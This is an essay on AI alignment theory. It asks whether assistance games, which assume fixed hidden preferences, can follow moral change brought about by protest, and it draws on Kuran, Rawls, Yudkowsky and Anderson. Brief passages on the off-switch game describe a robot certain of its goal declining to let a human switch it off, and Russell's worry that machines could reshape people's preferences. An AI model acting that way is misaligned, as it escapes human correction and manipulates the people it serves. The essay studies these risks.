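# Fixed hidden preferences and protest as a source of moral change

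## What assistance games assume, and what "values changed" can mean

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people want. Nobody can write that goal down completely, so much of the work relies on preference learning, in which an AI infers its goal from what people do and say. The best-known mathematical model of preference learning is the assistance game. In this game, a human and an AI share a single measure of success that only the human can see. The AI has to work out the measure by watching the human act, and the measure stays the same throughout the game.

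People's values may change over time. Some of the largest shifts on record, such as the turn against slavery and the acceptance of votes for women, came during long campaigns of protest. A machine built to uncover fixed, hidden preferences might follow such a shift or obstruct it, depending partly on the mathematics and partly on what one thinks happened to people's values.

### How the game works

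Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for two players, a human and a robot. ("Assistance game" is a later name for the same thing.) It runs like this:

1. Chance picks a starting state of the world and a value of θ, the reward parameter, which stands for what the human wants. Both players know the prior, meaning the probabilities behind that draw. Only the human sees θ itself.
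2. On each turn both players observe the state of the world and act, and each sees what the other did.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a number that depends on the state s, the human's action, the robot's action and θ.
4. The world moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the two actions, and the next turn begins with the same θ.

The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. The robot's reward depends on θ, which it cannot see, so the robot gains by learning about θ and the human gains by teaching it. After each human action, the robot can use Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the values of θ under which that action was more likely.

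A toy case from the 2016 paper shows how the teaching comes about. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-inventor of the game, solves it in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers. The human wants office supplies, and a paperclip is worth θ to her, somewhere between 0 and 1, while a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she makes two paperclips, a robot that began with every value of θ equally likely concludes that θ is above a half, puts it at 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips. This works out best for her only if θ is above 51/92, about 0.554. At θ = 0.52, the 92 paperclips are worth 92 × 0.52, or about 48. If she makes one paperclip and one staple instead, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is worth 51. So she makes one of each, despite slightly preferring paperclips, because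 of what the robot will infer.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identified the property that made the approach attractive for safety. A robot has a plan but does not know U, the plan's worth to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait, so that the human can switch it off. Suppose the robot gives a 90% chance to U being 10 and a 10% chance to U being −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because a human who knows her own mind stops the plan exactly when it would do harm. In general, waiting beats the best alternative by E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0), which is never negative and is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

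The result holds only if the human is reasonably competent and the robot is uncertain about U. If she decided by coin toss whether to switch the robot off, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to go ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting and does worse if the human errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the human first communicates her preferences. In that model, when her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

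When the human presses the switch, she gives the robot information. This changes what the robot believes but not what she wants, because the value of U was set before she acted. A robot built on this plan would treat a protest the same way, as information about what people already wanted.

### The static-preference assumption

The 2016 definition describes θ as "static reward parameters", and the proofs depend on θ staying fixed. The human's only private information is the value of θ, which she observes once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could therefore reduce a very hard two-player problem to an easier one for a single planner, who needs to track only the state of the world and the robot's beliefs about θ. If θ changed during the game, the human would keep receiving private information, and the reduction would need a new argument.

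Ten years later, the standard set-up is much the same. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) draw θ once, together with the starting state, and show θ only to the human. The robot updates by Bayes' rule after each human move. In their example, a person wants one of two shapes built out of blocks. They show that a robot can fail even at this if it interprets the person's moves as those of someone working alone. In one position they analyse, if such a robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move available to the person will stop it building that shape. A robot that interprets the moves as deliberate signals avoids this failure. So even when the goal is fixed, much depends on why the robot thinks people act as they do.

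*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. It lets θ differ from one round to the next, but nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. Nothing anyone does in round ten can alter what the human wants in round eleven, so the model excludes a march that changes minds. The paper also proves that learning to assist well has fundamental limits once preferences can depend on earlier rounds. That proof concerns an adversary who picks preferences to cause trouble, so it may not apply to a public that changes its mind after a march.

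In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call this the static-preference assumption, and they find it not only in assistance games but in most methods for training AI on human preferences. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. An assistant that assumes a single fixed θ has to treat both requests as evidence about the same hidden quantity, so at least one of them must misrepresent what she wants. It cannot conclude that what she wants changed between the two requests.

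*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that the usual reward models also treat preferences as asocial, as though other people had no part in them. That omission may matter as much for protest as the assumption that preferences are fixed, since a protest is an attempt by some people to affect others.

### What Russell says about preferences that change

Russell knows that the assumption of fixed preferences is false. In *Human Compatible* he calls the notion of a preference an idealisation and points out that nobody is born with the preferences of an adult. He also gives the example of second-century Rome, whose economy ran on slaves and whose public watched gladiators die. He argues that no sensible person now would want a machine to carry out Roman preferences, and that later generations may find present attitudes to animals just as repulsive.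 He concludes that machines must respond to changes in preferences "rather than fixing them in stone". He thinks his approach does this naturally, because the machine's task is to learn and serve the current preferences of living people.

That claim is about the design as described in words, and the formal game does not yet support it, because a robot that is certain θ never changes will average old evidence with new when it should discard the old. Russell concedes something close to this in an endnote, where he suggests that the game could next be extended to a human whose preferences "have not yet been formed".

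He separates preference update from preference change. In an update, someone learns more about what she already prefers. In a change, her preferences become different for some reason other than evidence about them. His extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery. He sees two problems with change. First, it is unclear whether the person's earlier or later wishes should govern a decision. Doctors face this problem when patients' views on end-of-life care shift as they fall ill. Second, it is hard to see why anyone would choose to change, since a person who prefers A to B has no obvious reason to undergo something that will make her pick B. The second problem matters less for protest, because the people whose preferences change have seldom chosen it.

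The machine's own influence is a further danger, because the easiest way to satisfy people may be to make them want things that are easier to provide. Russell does not think a ban on influence would work, because any useful robot will affect what its owner wants. He suggests that machines learn people's meta-preferences, their views about which ways of changing preferences are acceptable. His candidates include travel and open debate, whose outcomes people cannot predict but might be glad to accept. He advises "extreme caution" about deliberately engineering better preferences. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he still lists the plasticity of human preferences among the open problems.

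### Five things that can happen when "values change"

Abolition is a concrete example of the problem. Most people with political power had long accepted slavery, but within a few generations hardly anyone would defend it. If θ was fixed throughout, it must have included the objection to slavery from the start. If it did not include that objection, the game leaves out the change in values, which was the most important thing that happened.

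Choosing between those requires knowing what sort of change it was, because people say that "values changed" in at least five different situations.

1. People's factual beliefs changed. A woman stops sharing her grapes with the dog after reading that grapes poison dogs. She cared about the dog all along.
2. People stopped hiding what they wanted. Everyone in an office says they enjoy the Friday drinks until one person admits to hating them, and it turns out that most of the others would also like to go home. Social scientists call the earlier pretence preference falsification.
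3. People found out what they wanted all along. Russell has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people adore and others compare to sewage. He does not know which camp he belongs to, but he holds that there is already a fact of the matter, and that a mouthful would settle it.
4. Their ends changed. A man with no interest in football marries into a family of supporters, and ten years later a defeat ruins his weekend. He now cares, for its own sake, about something that meant nothing to him before.
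5. Different people's claims came to count. Two parents who have always picked the family holiday start giving their children a vote, and the family goes to the beach instead of the museums. Nobody's taste in holidays has changed.

The last two are easy to confuse, because those in charge may come to care about someone and so start to count that person's claims. In his book, Russell writes Alice's utility as her own well-being plus a coefficient times Bob's. If that coefficient rises, Alice's ends have changed. If a society that used to add up only the utilities of people like Alice begins to include Bob's, his claims have come to count. This can happen while Alice remains as indifferent to him as ever, for instance because he has won the vote. A group's preferences can also change when its membership changes. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that an AI could shift what a society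 prefers by changing individuals or by influencing demographic change.

The basic assistance game has no room for any of the five. Both players see the current state of the world, so the human has no mistake about it to correct. She has no colleagues to hide from, she knows θ, θ does not move, and there is only one of her. Researchers can repair most of this and keep θ fixed. Russell's essay mentions existing versions of the game for people who do not know their own preferences and for several people at once, and a false belief or a pretence can likewise go into the model as something that stands between θ and behaviour. A change of ends is the exception. It is a change in θ, if θ means what a person wants. (Some authors use the symbol more broadly. For Carroll and colleagues it covers a person's whole cognitive state, beliefs and emotions included, so the dog owner would get a new θ as well.)

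The line between discovering an end and acquiring one is also less clear than the list suggests. Someone could insist that the football convert had a latent love of the game and his in-laws only brought it out. With enough ingenuity, one can redescribe almost any change of ends this way, and much of the disagreement about protest is over when the redescription explains anything.

### Four views of protest and preference learning

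On the revelation view, protest shows values that people already hold, or would hold if they knew more and had thought longer, so θ can stay fixed even through a moral revolution. On the creation view, protest helps to form new values, which an AI watching beforehand could not have uncovered because they did not yet exist. A third view is that preference learning still works if θ can change, as it does in the changing-reward models of Carroll and colleagues. The fourth is that an AI which affects people's values must also judge how those values change. For judging these changes, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast the AI may shift someone's preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes permissible change from manipulation, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer norms that the people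 affected have negotiated.

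## The view that protest reveals values people already hold

On the revelation view, the public already had the values the protesters appealed to, so an assistance game correctly treats a protest as evidence about a fixed θ. "Already" could mean that people were hiding what they thought, had failed to notice what their own principles required, or had not yet found out what they wanted.

### A petition as evidence

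Suppose an AI serves a public that has long lived with some institution. The AI gives a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that the public would reject the institution, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that it would keep it. Then a mass petition arrives, calling for abolition. The AI thinks that such a petition had a 0.6 chance of appearing if the public would reject the institution and a 0.1 chance if it would not. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the public would reject it is

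(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.4.

One petition raises the probability that the public would not keep the institution from 0.1 to 0.4, so the AI still thinks the public would probably keep it. A second petition with the same chances of appearing would raise the figure to 0.8 if it were independent of the first. Two petitions by the same organisers are not independent, so the second should count for less. If no petition had appeared, the probability would have fallen from 0.1 to about 0.05.

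The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the AI had started at 0.001, the petition would have raised it only to about 0.006, and an AI that started at zero would stay at zero no matter how many petitions arrived. An AI with a fixed θ can follow a moral revolution only if its designers gave some weight beforehand to an outcome that most people at the time may have found absurd.

The calculation also doesn't specify what "would reject" means, and the case for a fixed θ depends on the meaning. It could mean rejecting the institution in a secret ballot, after thinking through one's own principles, or after years of experience and reflection.

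### Values hidden by pressure

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) set out to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including the people who led them. He argued that people who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, which he called preference falsification.

In his model each person has a private preference x, the position she would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference y, the position she declares. Both lie between 0 (the government's programme) and 1 (the opposition's). She chooses y to maximise

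V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x).

R is the benefit to her reputation, which grows with the number of people who publicly take the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as y moves away from x. She ignores her own effect on the outcome, because one voice among millions hardly matters. So a person who privately hates the government will support it in public until she expects the opposition to reach a certain size. This size is her threshold, and it is lower the more she dislikes the government.

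*COU 4*, an exercise for students of the model, uses a group of ten to show how a few dissenters can set off many. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others she must see protesting before she joins. The ten thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The person with threshold 0 protests, but everyone else needs to see at least two protesters, so no one joins her.

Now one of the people with a threshold of 2 retires. Her employer can no longer punish her, so her threshold falls to 1 and she joins the first protester. Two protesters are enough for the other person with a threshold of 2, three are enough for the next, and so on until nine people are protesting. Only the last, who would need to see ten others, stays at home.

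One woman's retirement has increased the protest from one person to nine without changing anyone's private preferences. A robot that inferred support for change directly from behaviour would estimate it at 10% one week and 90% the next. If it also accounted for each person's threshold for joining, it could explain both weeks with the same preferences, θ.

Nine people protesting does not show that all nine wanted change, because people can also be pressured into joining. In Kuran's model, a revolution can end with everyone publicly backing the opposition, including people who would have voted to keep the old government in a secret ballot. He observes that many of the Shah's supporters in Iran went over to Khomeini's side as the Shah's defeat grew more likely. The person with a threshold of 8 may likewise be joining for her own safety. Protesting early, when it is dangerous, is better evidence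 of what someone privately wants than joining late.

Silence under pressure, however, is weak evidence. Suppose that harsh penalties make the petition ten times less likely under either hypothesis, so that its chances are 0.06 and 0.01. If the petition appears anyway, the AI still raises its estimate from 0.1 to 0.4, because the ratio of the two chances is the same. If it does not appear, the AI lowers its estimate only to 0.095. An AI that ignored the penalties would have treated the same silence as good evidence of consent.

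The historical evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fell, a CIA study judged his position to be very secure. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. Hidden opposition would produce this kind of surprise, but so would a rapid change of mind, so Kuran needs further evidence to distinguish between them. He points out that discontent and revolt often do not occur together, and cites Snyder and Tilly's finding that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 did not rise and fall with mass discontent. That finding fits a model in which revolt depends on what people expect of one another, but it does not show that their private views stayed the same.

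*Now out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 paper on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, argues that people who hid their antipathy to the regime misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. They knew what they wanted but not how many others wanted it. This uncertainty gives organisers a reason to exaggerate public discontent. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to manipulate people's beliefs about the level of anti-government feeling. An AI can be misled in the same way. If skilled organisers could produce the mass petition with probability 0.4 even from a contented public, its arrival would raise the AI's estimate from 0.1 to only about 0.14.

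### Values implied by shared principles

Preference falsification cannot explain why a public would defend an institution even in a secret ballot. In such cases, the revelation view depends on the further claim that people can sincerely defend a practice while holding principles that condemn it.

The philosopher John Rawls bases his account of protest on this view in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience* (an extract from *A Theory of Justice*). He defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice, arguing from the conception of justice that already underlies the constitution rather than from religion, private morality or self-interest. In effect, they ask whether the majority will honour its own principles or publicly break them.

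In *I Have a Dream*, Martin Luther King (1963) expressed the same thought as a debt. He told the marchers in Washington that they had come "to cash a check", because the Constitution and the Declaration of Independence were a promissory note to every American and America had defaulted on it for its citizens of colour. (According to the King Institute's *I Have a Dream*, the metaphor came from his adviser Clarence Jones.) A debt exists before anyone tries to collect it, so on this view the march created no new obligation. A few months earlier, in *Letter from a Birmingham Jail*, King (1963) had told white clergymen that nonviolent protesters do not create tension but "merely bring to the surface the hidden tension that is already alive".

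On this view, θ in an assistance game would represent how much the public cares about equal liberty. Public support for segregation would be a mistake about what equal liberty requires, and protest would correct that mistake without changing θ. A robot could learn θ only if its model of people allowed for errors in applying their principles to particular cases. Otherwise, it would treat their support for segregation as direct evidence of what they value.

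Rawls also suggests where such a robot should look for the majority's values. He thinks that willingness to accept the legal penalty helps to convince others that the protesters are sincere, but this is evidence about the protesters, who are usually a minority. The majority is more likely to show its sense of justice when it cannot bring itself to suppress the protest as harshly as the law allows. The robot would therefore learn more about the majority's values from how the police and courts behave, and from whether voters tolerate it, than from the size of the march.

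But a majority can also give way to protest for reasons that have nothing to do with justice. In his letter, King explains that the Birmingham campaigners chose the Easter season, the busiest shopping period apart from Christmas, to put economic pressure on the merchants. A shopkeeper who takes down a segregation sign to win back customers shows how much he values their money, whether or not he thinks segregation is unjust.

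Rawls limits the argument even more sharply, to a "nearly just" democracy where citizens broadly accept one another as equals. Their reasons may differ as long as they reach similar judgements, which he calls overlapping consensus. If they disagree about fundamentals, civil disobedience in his view loses its basis. He contrasts the civil disobedient with the militant, who thinks the majority's sense of justice is wrong or has no effect, and so attacks it instead of appealing to it. He says that where people believe the law reflects the order of nature and the ruler governs by divine right, subjects can plead but have no standing to disobey.

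Given these limits, the view fits the United States of 1963 much better than a society that regards some people as slaves by nature. How well it fits the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage depends on what their audiences already believed, which is a historical question.

### Values their holders have not discovered

People may also lack an opinion to hide or a principle to apply, simply because they have never tried the alternative. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, changed the assistance game to allow for this. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with different, unknown payout rates, and the player has to find the best one by trying them. In the assistive version, chance fixes the payout rates θ at the start, and they never change. Each round then has three steps:

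1. The human asks for an arm, based on the rewards she has seen so far.
2. The robot, which has seen her requests but none of the rewards, pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid.

Chan and colleagues introduce the problem by saying that people's preferences change with experience, but in their mathematics the human's preferences, θ, are fixed and only her estimate of them changes. Her behaviour can therefore shift a great deal while her preferences stay the same, as the view that protest reveals existing values requires.

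Whether the robot knows that the person is learning matters a lot. Suppose a familiar café serves good coffee half the time, and a new one four times in five. A customer tries the new café once and gets a bad coffee. If she always goes to the café with the best record so far, she never returns. A robot that takes her most frequent choice to be her preference will keep sending her to the worse café forever. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot can get permanently stuck with a learner who always picks what looks best so far. They also prove that a better robot exists for any person who most often picks the option with the best record. This robot keeps making her try every option, but less and less often, and otherwise chooses the one she has asked for most. In the long run, the average loss per round falls to zero.

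Their simulations used four arms and 50 rounds. One simulated human chose the best arm so far nine times in ten and a random arm otherwise. Compared with having no robot, a robot that modelled her learning raised her total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed she already knew what she liked lowered it by 3.95. The easiest people to help were often those whose choices revealed the most about the rewards they had received. One simple strategy is to repeat a choice if it produced a reward and switch at random if it did not. A person using it alone never settles on the best arm, but the robot can infer from each choice exactly what happened in the last round. With the robot's help, this strategy lost 3.5 in reward compared with always pulling the best arm, nearly matching the 3.2 lost by the best unassisted strategy. By analogy, a public that objects whenever something goes wrong may be easier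 to serve than one that adapts in silence.

All of these humans were short computer programs, and nothing they did in one round changed the rewards available in the next. A public that considers giving women the vote cannot try it briefly and then go back. Still, the lock-in result should worry anyone who believes in a fixed θ, because a public may never have tried an arrangement it would prefer, and an assistant that keeps giving it what it usually asks for can stop it from ever finding out. On the revelation view, one thing a protest movement does is make people consider an arm they would not have pulled.

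The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea of undiscovered values much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In a plain sense, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should serve all of humanity's wishes in this sense. Its target would be a version of idealised values, namely what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together.

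He was thinking of moral change in particular. Slavery once seemed normal and harmless to most people, and he wants the AI to work out which present practices later generations will see as wrong, as people now see slavery. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If the method worked, an AI built in a slaveholding society could have found the objection to slavery before the public did. Protest would then be both evidence of what people conclude once they hear the argument and part of the reflection, done in public.

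Yudkowsky does not trust all such predictions equally, and he describes them with three rough measures. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the idealised wish to the person now, spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how far it contradicts itself. If Fred would agree at once on hearing where the diamond is, the distance is short. If he would first need a long education and much argument, it is medium. If the wish would make no sense to him now, it is long. As all three measures grow, the AI should become reluctant to pursue a positive goal, but it should remain fairly willing to block something that people would later regret. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to predict, it should shut down safely. Yudkowsky is stricter about interference between people. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should leave it there, because people are too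 fond of interfering with others for their own good.

### Objections to a fixed target

A person's idealised values might depend on how the person reaches them. Someone who reads the abolitionists before the planters' economists may end up with different views from someone who reads them in the opposite order. Yudkowsky accepts this possibility, and thinks that different starting definitions of the ideal may lead to different values or may all converge. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game will die out. Perhaps the hunter could have become the scientist with enough education, but he could also have become many other people, so it is hard to see why the scientist's interests were the ones he had all along.

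The usual reply is to act only where the routes agree. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes overlaying all the reflective equilibria that humanity might reach and doing what has the most coherent support among them. A reflective equilibrium is a state in which people's principles fit their judgements about particular cases. If nearly every route out of an eighteenth-century slaveholding society ends with people rejecting slavery, it hardly matters that the routes disagree about much else.

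This is a good reply for any question on which the routes agree. But nobody can run them to check, and somebody has to choose which ones to include, since a planter who spends another hundred years talking only to other planters has also reflected at length. Where the routes disagree, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for humanity to decide, and he says that the extrapolated volition may change as people make more decisions. There is no fixed θ to find for those questions, so he only partly supports the revelation view.

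Appeals to shared principles raise a different difficulty because they also reinterpret those principles. When King described the founders' promise to all men, he added "yes, Black men as well as white men". He had to add this because many Americans had never read the promise that way. King revealed an existing commitment if the promise had always covered Black Americans, but if the founders and most of their readers had meant something narrower, he changed its meaning and then asked the country to honour the new version. Rawls makes this hard to settle, since he holds that each citizen is responsible for her own reading of the principles and need not always accept that of a court or legislature.

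Rawls compares this with science, where researchers also judge for themselves and no final authority exists, yet some theories fit the evidence better than others. People can also commit themselves to more than they realise. Someone who accepts the axioms of geometry is committed to theorems she has never heard of. But a theorem follows from its axioms whoever does the proof, while principles such as liberty have less definite implications. Slaveholders also appealed to liberty, by which they meant the freedom to do as they liked with their property. Where one principle supports both sides, something else decided between them, and defenders of the revelation view have to show that this was also in θ.

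Long silence is another problem for this view. Kuran's model takes private preferences as given when people decide what to say, but lets them shift for outside reasons, such as an economic slump or the arrival of television. According to Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of his book, he later argued that private opinion itself eventually turns against ideas that people cannot express in public. Someone who has never heard that women should have the same education as men may not think of it at all. After enough generations of pressure, a secret ballot would give the same result as a public one, and there would be no hidden preference left for protest to reveal.

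A defender can answer that such people would still object if they heard the case and thought it over. That may be true, but it replaces hidden preferences with idealised ones. Mathematicians can often rewrite changing values as one fixed function of circumstances, but the revelation view needs values that people recognisably held. Idealised preferences also give an AI less evidence to work from. An AI can check its prediction of a secret ballot by holding one, but nobody can hold a ballot of people's idealised selves. In the petition calculation, the 0.6 and the 0.1 would therefore have to come from somebody's guess about what people would conclude after reflection.

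## The view that protest creates new values

On the creation view, people work out what they value partly by arguing, refusing to cooperate and living under new rules, and a different campaign might have left them valuing something else. So there is often no answer yet to what they would conclude after reflection, and without one, a guess cannot be right.

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, has given one of the most detailed accounts of how protest changes moral beliefs, drawing mostly on the history of slavery. She does not call it a creation view, and parts of it fit the view that protest reveals existing values. She asks how anyone can tell that a moral change was for the better without assuming that present beliefs are right. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she answers that one should examine how the change came about. If people changed their beliefs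 because they learned something, that is a reason to think the result is progress. The two ways of learning she names are reducing bias and "experiments in living", in which people try a new social arrangement and find out whether they can accept it.

### How power distorts moral judgement

In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson says that what people owe one another depends on which principles everyone could accept together. This makes moral inquiry partly empirical, because nobody can tell by reflection alone what other people can accept. Philosophers are badly placed to find out because they are few and unlike most people.

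People with unchecked power over others are in an even worse position, because they can enforce their wishes and so seldom have to notice a difference between what they want and what is right. Anderson's example is Condorcet, an Enlightenment philosopher who opposed slavery. He wanted women to have equal rights at once, since any delay would prolong an injustice. He agreed that slavery was also a grave injustice, yet he wanted to end it over decades. According to Tam's summary of Anderson in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, this was because Condorcet imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge, and that their former masters could teach them to handle freedom responsibly. His principle was right, but his predictions about emancipation were biased.

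Moral argument did little to correct such bias. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer follows Anderson in describing how slavery's defenders answered the abolitionists. They reconciled the Golden Rule with social inequality. When abolitionists objected to chains, defenders replied that the military used them too. When abolitionists objected that slaves were dependent and had no political rights, defenders replied that the same was true of women. They answered objections to violence by pointing to the forced labour and beatings that many children endured.

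These replies worked because consistency requires only that people treat like cases alike, and there is always more than one way to do that. Someone who sees that slaves and wives are in a similar position can free both or neither. In an example Sauer borrows, I mow my lawn but not yours, though there is no relevant difference between them. I could become consistent by mowing yours too or by no longer mowing mine. Consistency alone could not determine which option people chose, just as appeals to liberty could not settle the slavery debate, because both sides made them.

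### Contention and experiments in living

Anderson thinks contention corrected the bias. She uses the word to mean complaining about a rule, demanding a change and behaving in ways that stop the rule from working as usual. Contention ranges from petitions through boycotts and strikes to riots and war.

Contention forces powerful people to listen, because they can no longer carry on as before. In the American South, Anderson says, defenders of segregation were happy to let people talk forever. Contention also provides information. Slaveholders wrote volumes arguing that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North, but slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to ask for enslavement. Anderson treats each escape, broken tool or stolen pig as a declaration that the slave did not accept the system.

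A robot in an assistance game could learn a great deal from who escaped and in which direction, without θ having to change. But it would have to count the slaves' preferences as part of θ. A robot that served only the owners would treat the same escapes as a problem to solve for them.

Contention also changed what people demanded. According to Tam's summary, white abolitionists tended to think slavery was wrong because of its cruelty and deprivation, and called for sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists replied that the aim should be full political and legal rights. Slaves who freed themselves or fought in wars showed abilities that others said they lacked. Sauer adds that pity runs out easily and that demanding respect worked better. The two aims also lead to different laws, because someone who pities slaves may be content with a rule against whipping.

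Experiments in living supplied another kind of evidence. Sauer quotes Anderson's estimate that about 95% of the world's population once worked under some form of compulsion, such as slavery, serfdom or debt bondage. Many people therefore doubted that an economy could survive without it. In *Democratic Experiments*, Fuerstein recounts how emancipation tested the common assumption that freed slaves would work only enough to subsist. Economic incentives turned out to be enough to get them to work more than that, and industrialisation made prosperity less dependent on plantation work. The assumption had rested largely on the idea that Black people were naturally lazy, so the result counted against that idea as well.

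The experiments so far correct mistakes about facts, which a model with a fixed θ can handle. The best evidence for the creation view is how the idea of freedom changed after slavery. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson studies Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all tried free labour after abolition. She argues that freed people, by fighting over its terms, helped shape what their societies understood freedom to mean. Many of them grew food for their own families instead of sugar and refused to work long hours. White observers called this laziness, although they claimed to hold the republican ideal of being one's own boss. Anderson concludes that the freed people's participation produced more freedom than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have.

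The freed people had probably wanted to be their own bosses all along, but a public understanding of freedom that included this was new. An AI that had learned what "freedom" meant from the leading white abolitionists would have learned a narrower meaning.

Fuerstein thinks that experiments can change people's feelings as well as their predictions. People learn to respond to one another's concerns through their relationships, and social rules affect who meets whom and on what terms. If so, people in a segregated society may be unable to develop the feelings they would have in an integrated one by reflection alone. He points out that action often comes before public agreement. After the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, massive opposition took many years to fade. Same-sex marriage began to win broad support in the United States after a series of victories in courts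 and legislatures.

Opinion may already have been changing for other reasons, so the order of events does not show that the new laws changed people's minds. Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, attributes the rapid change in attitudes mostly to gay people coming out to relatives, friends and colleagues who already loved and trusted them. This fits the revelation view at least as well, since people were responding to a new fact with affection they already had.

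### Wrongs without a name

In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams calls what movements do "engaged moral inquiry". She argues that injustice is more than the absence of justice, so nobody can fully understand it without looking closely at how people experience it. Movements therefore produce moral knowledge as well as pressure. They have to convince others that a situation is unjust, that a reasonable remedy exists and that people could achieve it. Much of this work is on language, including naming injustices that had no name.

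Miranda Fricker's book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) contains the best-known example. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University, where an eminent professor kept touching her against her will. The stress made her ill. She asked for a transfer and resigned when she did not get one. To claim unemployment benefit, she had to explain why she had left. She could not find a way to describe it, so she said her reasons were personal and lost the claim. When she met with other women, they found they all had similar stories. They planned a public meeting in 1975 and needed something to write on the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before someone suggested "sexual harassment".

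Fricker calls Wood's situation a hermeneutical injustice. A society has a shared stock of concepts for making sense of experience, and some groups have little say in what goes into it because few of their members work in law, politics, journalism or universities. The concepts they need most may therefore be missing. The professor also lacked the concept, which did him no harm, but its absence left Wood unable to explain to an official, and to some extent to herself, what was wrong.

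On the creation view, the women reported a preference and also helped create a new value. Before 1975, no survey could have asked whether people wanted employers to prevent sexual harassment, and an AI without the concept could not have considered whether they did. People who later valued a workplace without harassment had acquired a value that depended on the new concept.

But Wood wanted the professor to stop before anyone had named what he was doing. The other women recognised her story at once, which suggests that they already understood much of it. They lacked a way to see many separate incidents as one wrong, and to make a claim that an employer or a court would accept. Their aversion to the behaviour already existed, so it could belong to a fixed θ. The public's commitment to preventing it is harder to attribute to a fixed θ, because most of the public had never thought of these incidents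 as a single kind of thing. The example therefore supports the creation view more strongly for public values than for the women's own values.

### Remaking shared principles

In Rawls's account, protesters use civil disobedience to ask the majority to honour principles it already accepts. The philosopher Robin Celikates, in *Rethinking Civil Disobedience as a Practice of Contestation* (2016), thinks this account understates what protest can do and sets too many requirements for protesters. He defines civil disobedience as principled, collective and deliberately illegal protest that aims to change laws, policies or institutions. Unlike Rawls, he does not require protesters to appeal to the majority's sense of justice, announce themselves in public or accept punishment. His definition also covers protest by people whom the state does not recognise as citizens, such as undocumented migrants.

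Celikates belongs to a tradition called radical democracy, which holds that the people keep their power to make their own rules after a constitution exists. Official institutions tend to become rigid, and those they exclude can seldom change them through official channels. When excluded people break the law together, they help decide what the shared principles should be. Celikates could therefore see King, in his Washington speech, as helping to rewrite the founders' promise, whereas Rawls could see him as a citizen interpreting it correctly.

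In an assistance game, protest as Rawls describes it would help a robot learn people's hidden preferences, θ, while protest as Celikates describes it would change them. The protesters' words would be the same in both cases, so the robot could not tell from the words alone which was happening.

Even if protest creates new values, those values may not be better than the old ones. A movement to take rights away could also say that it was remaking shared principles. For Celikates, "civil" implies that protesters recognise some bond with their opponents and restrain themselves accordingly. This excludes a campaign to destroy or expel those opponents, but not a polite, orderly campaign against women's suffrage.

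### Whether the process can show that a change is progress

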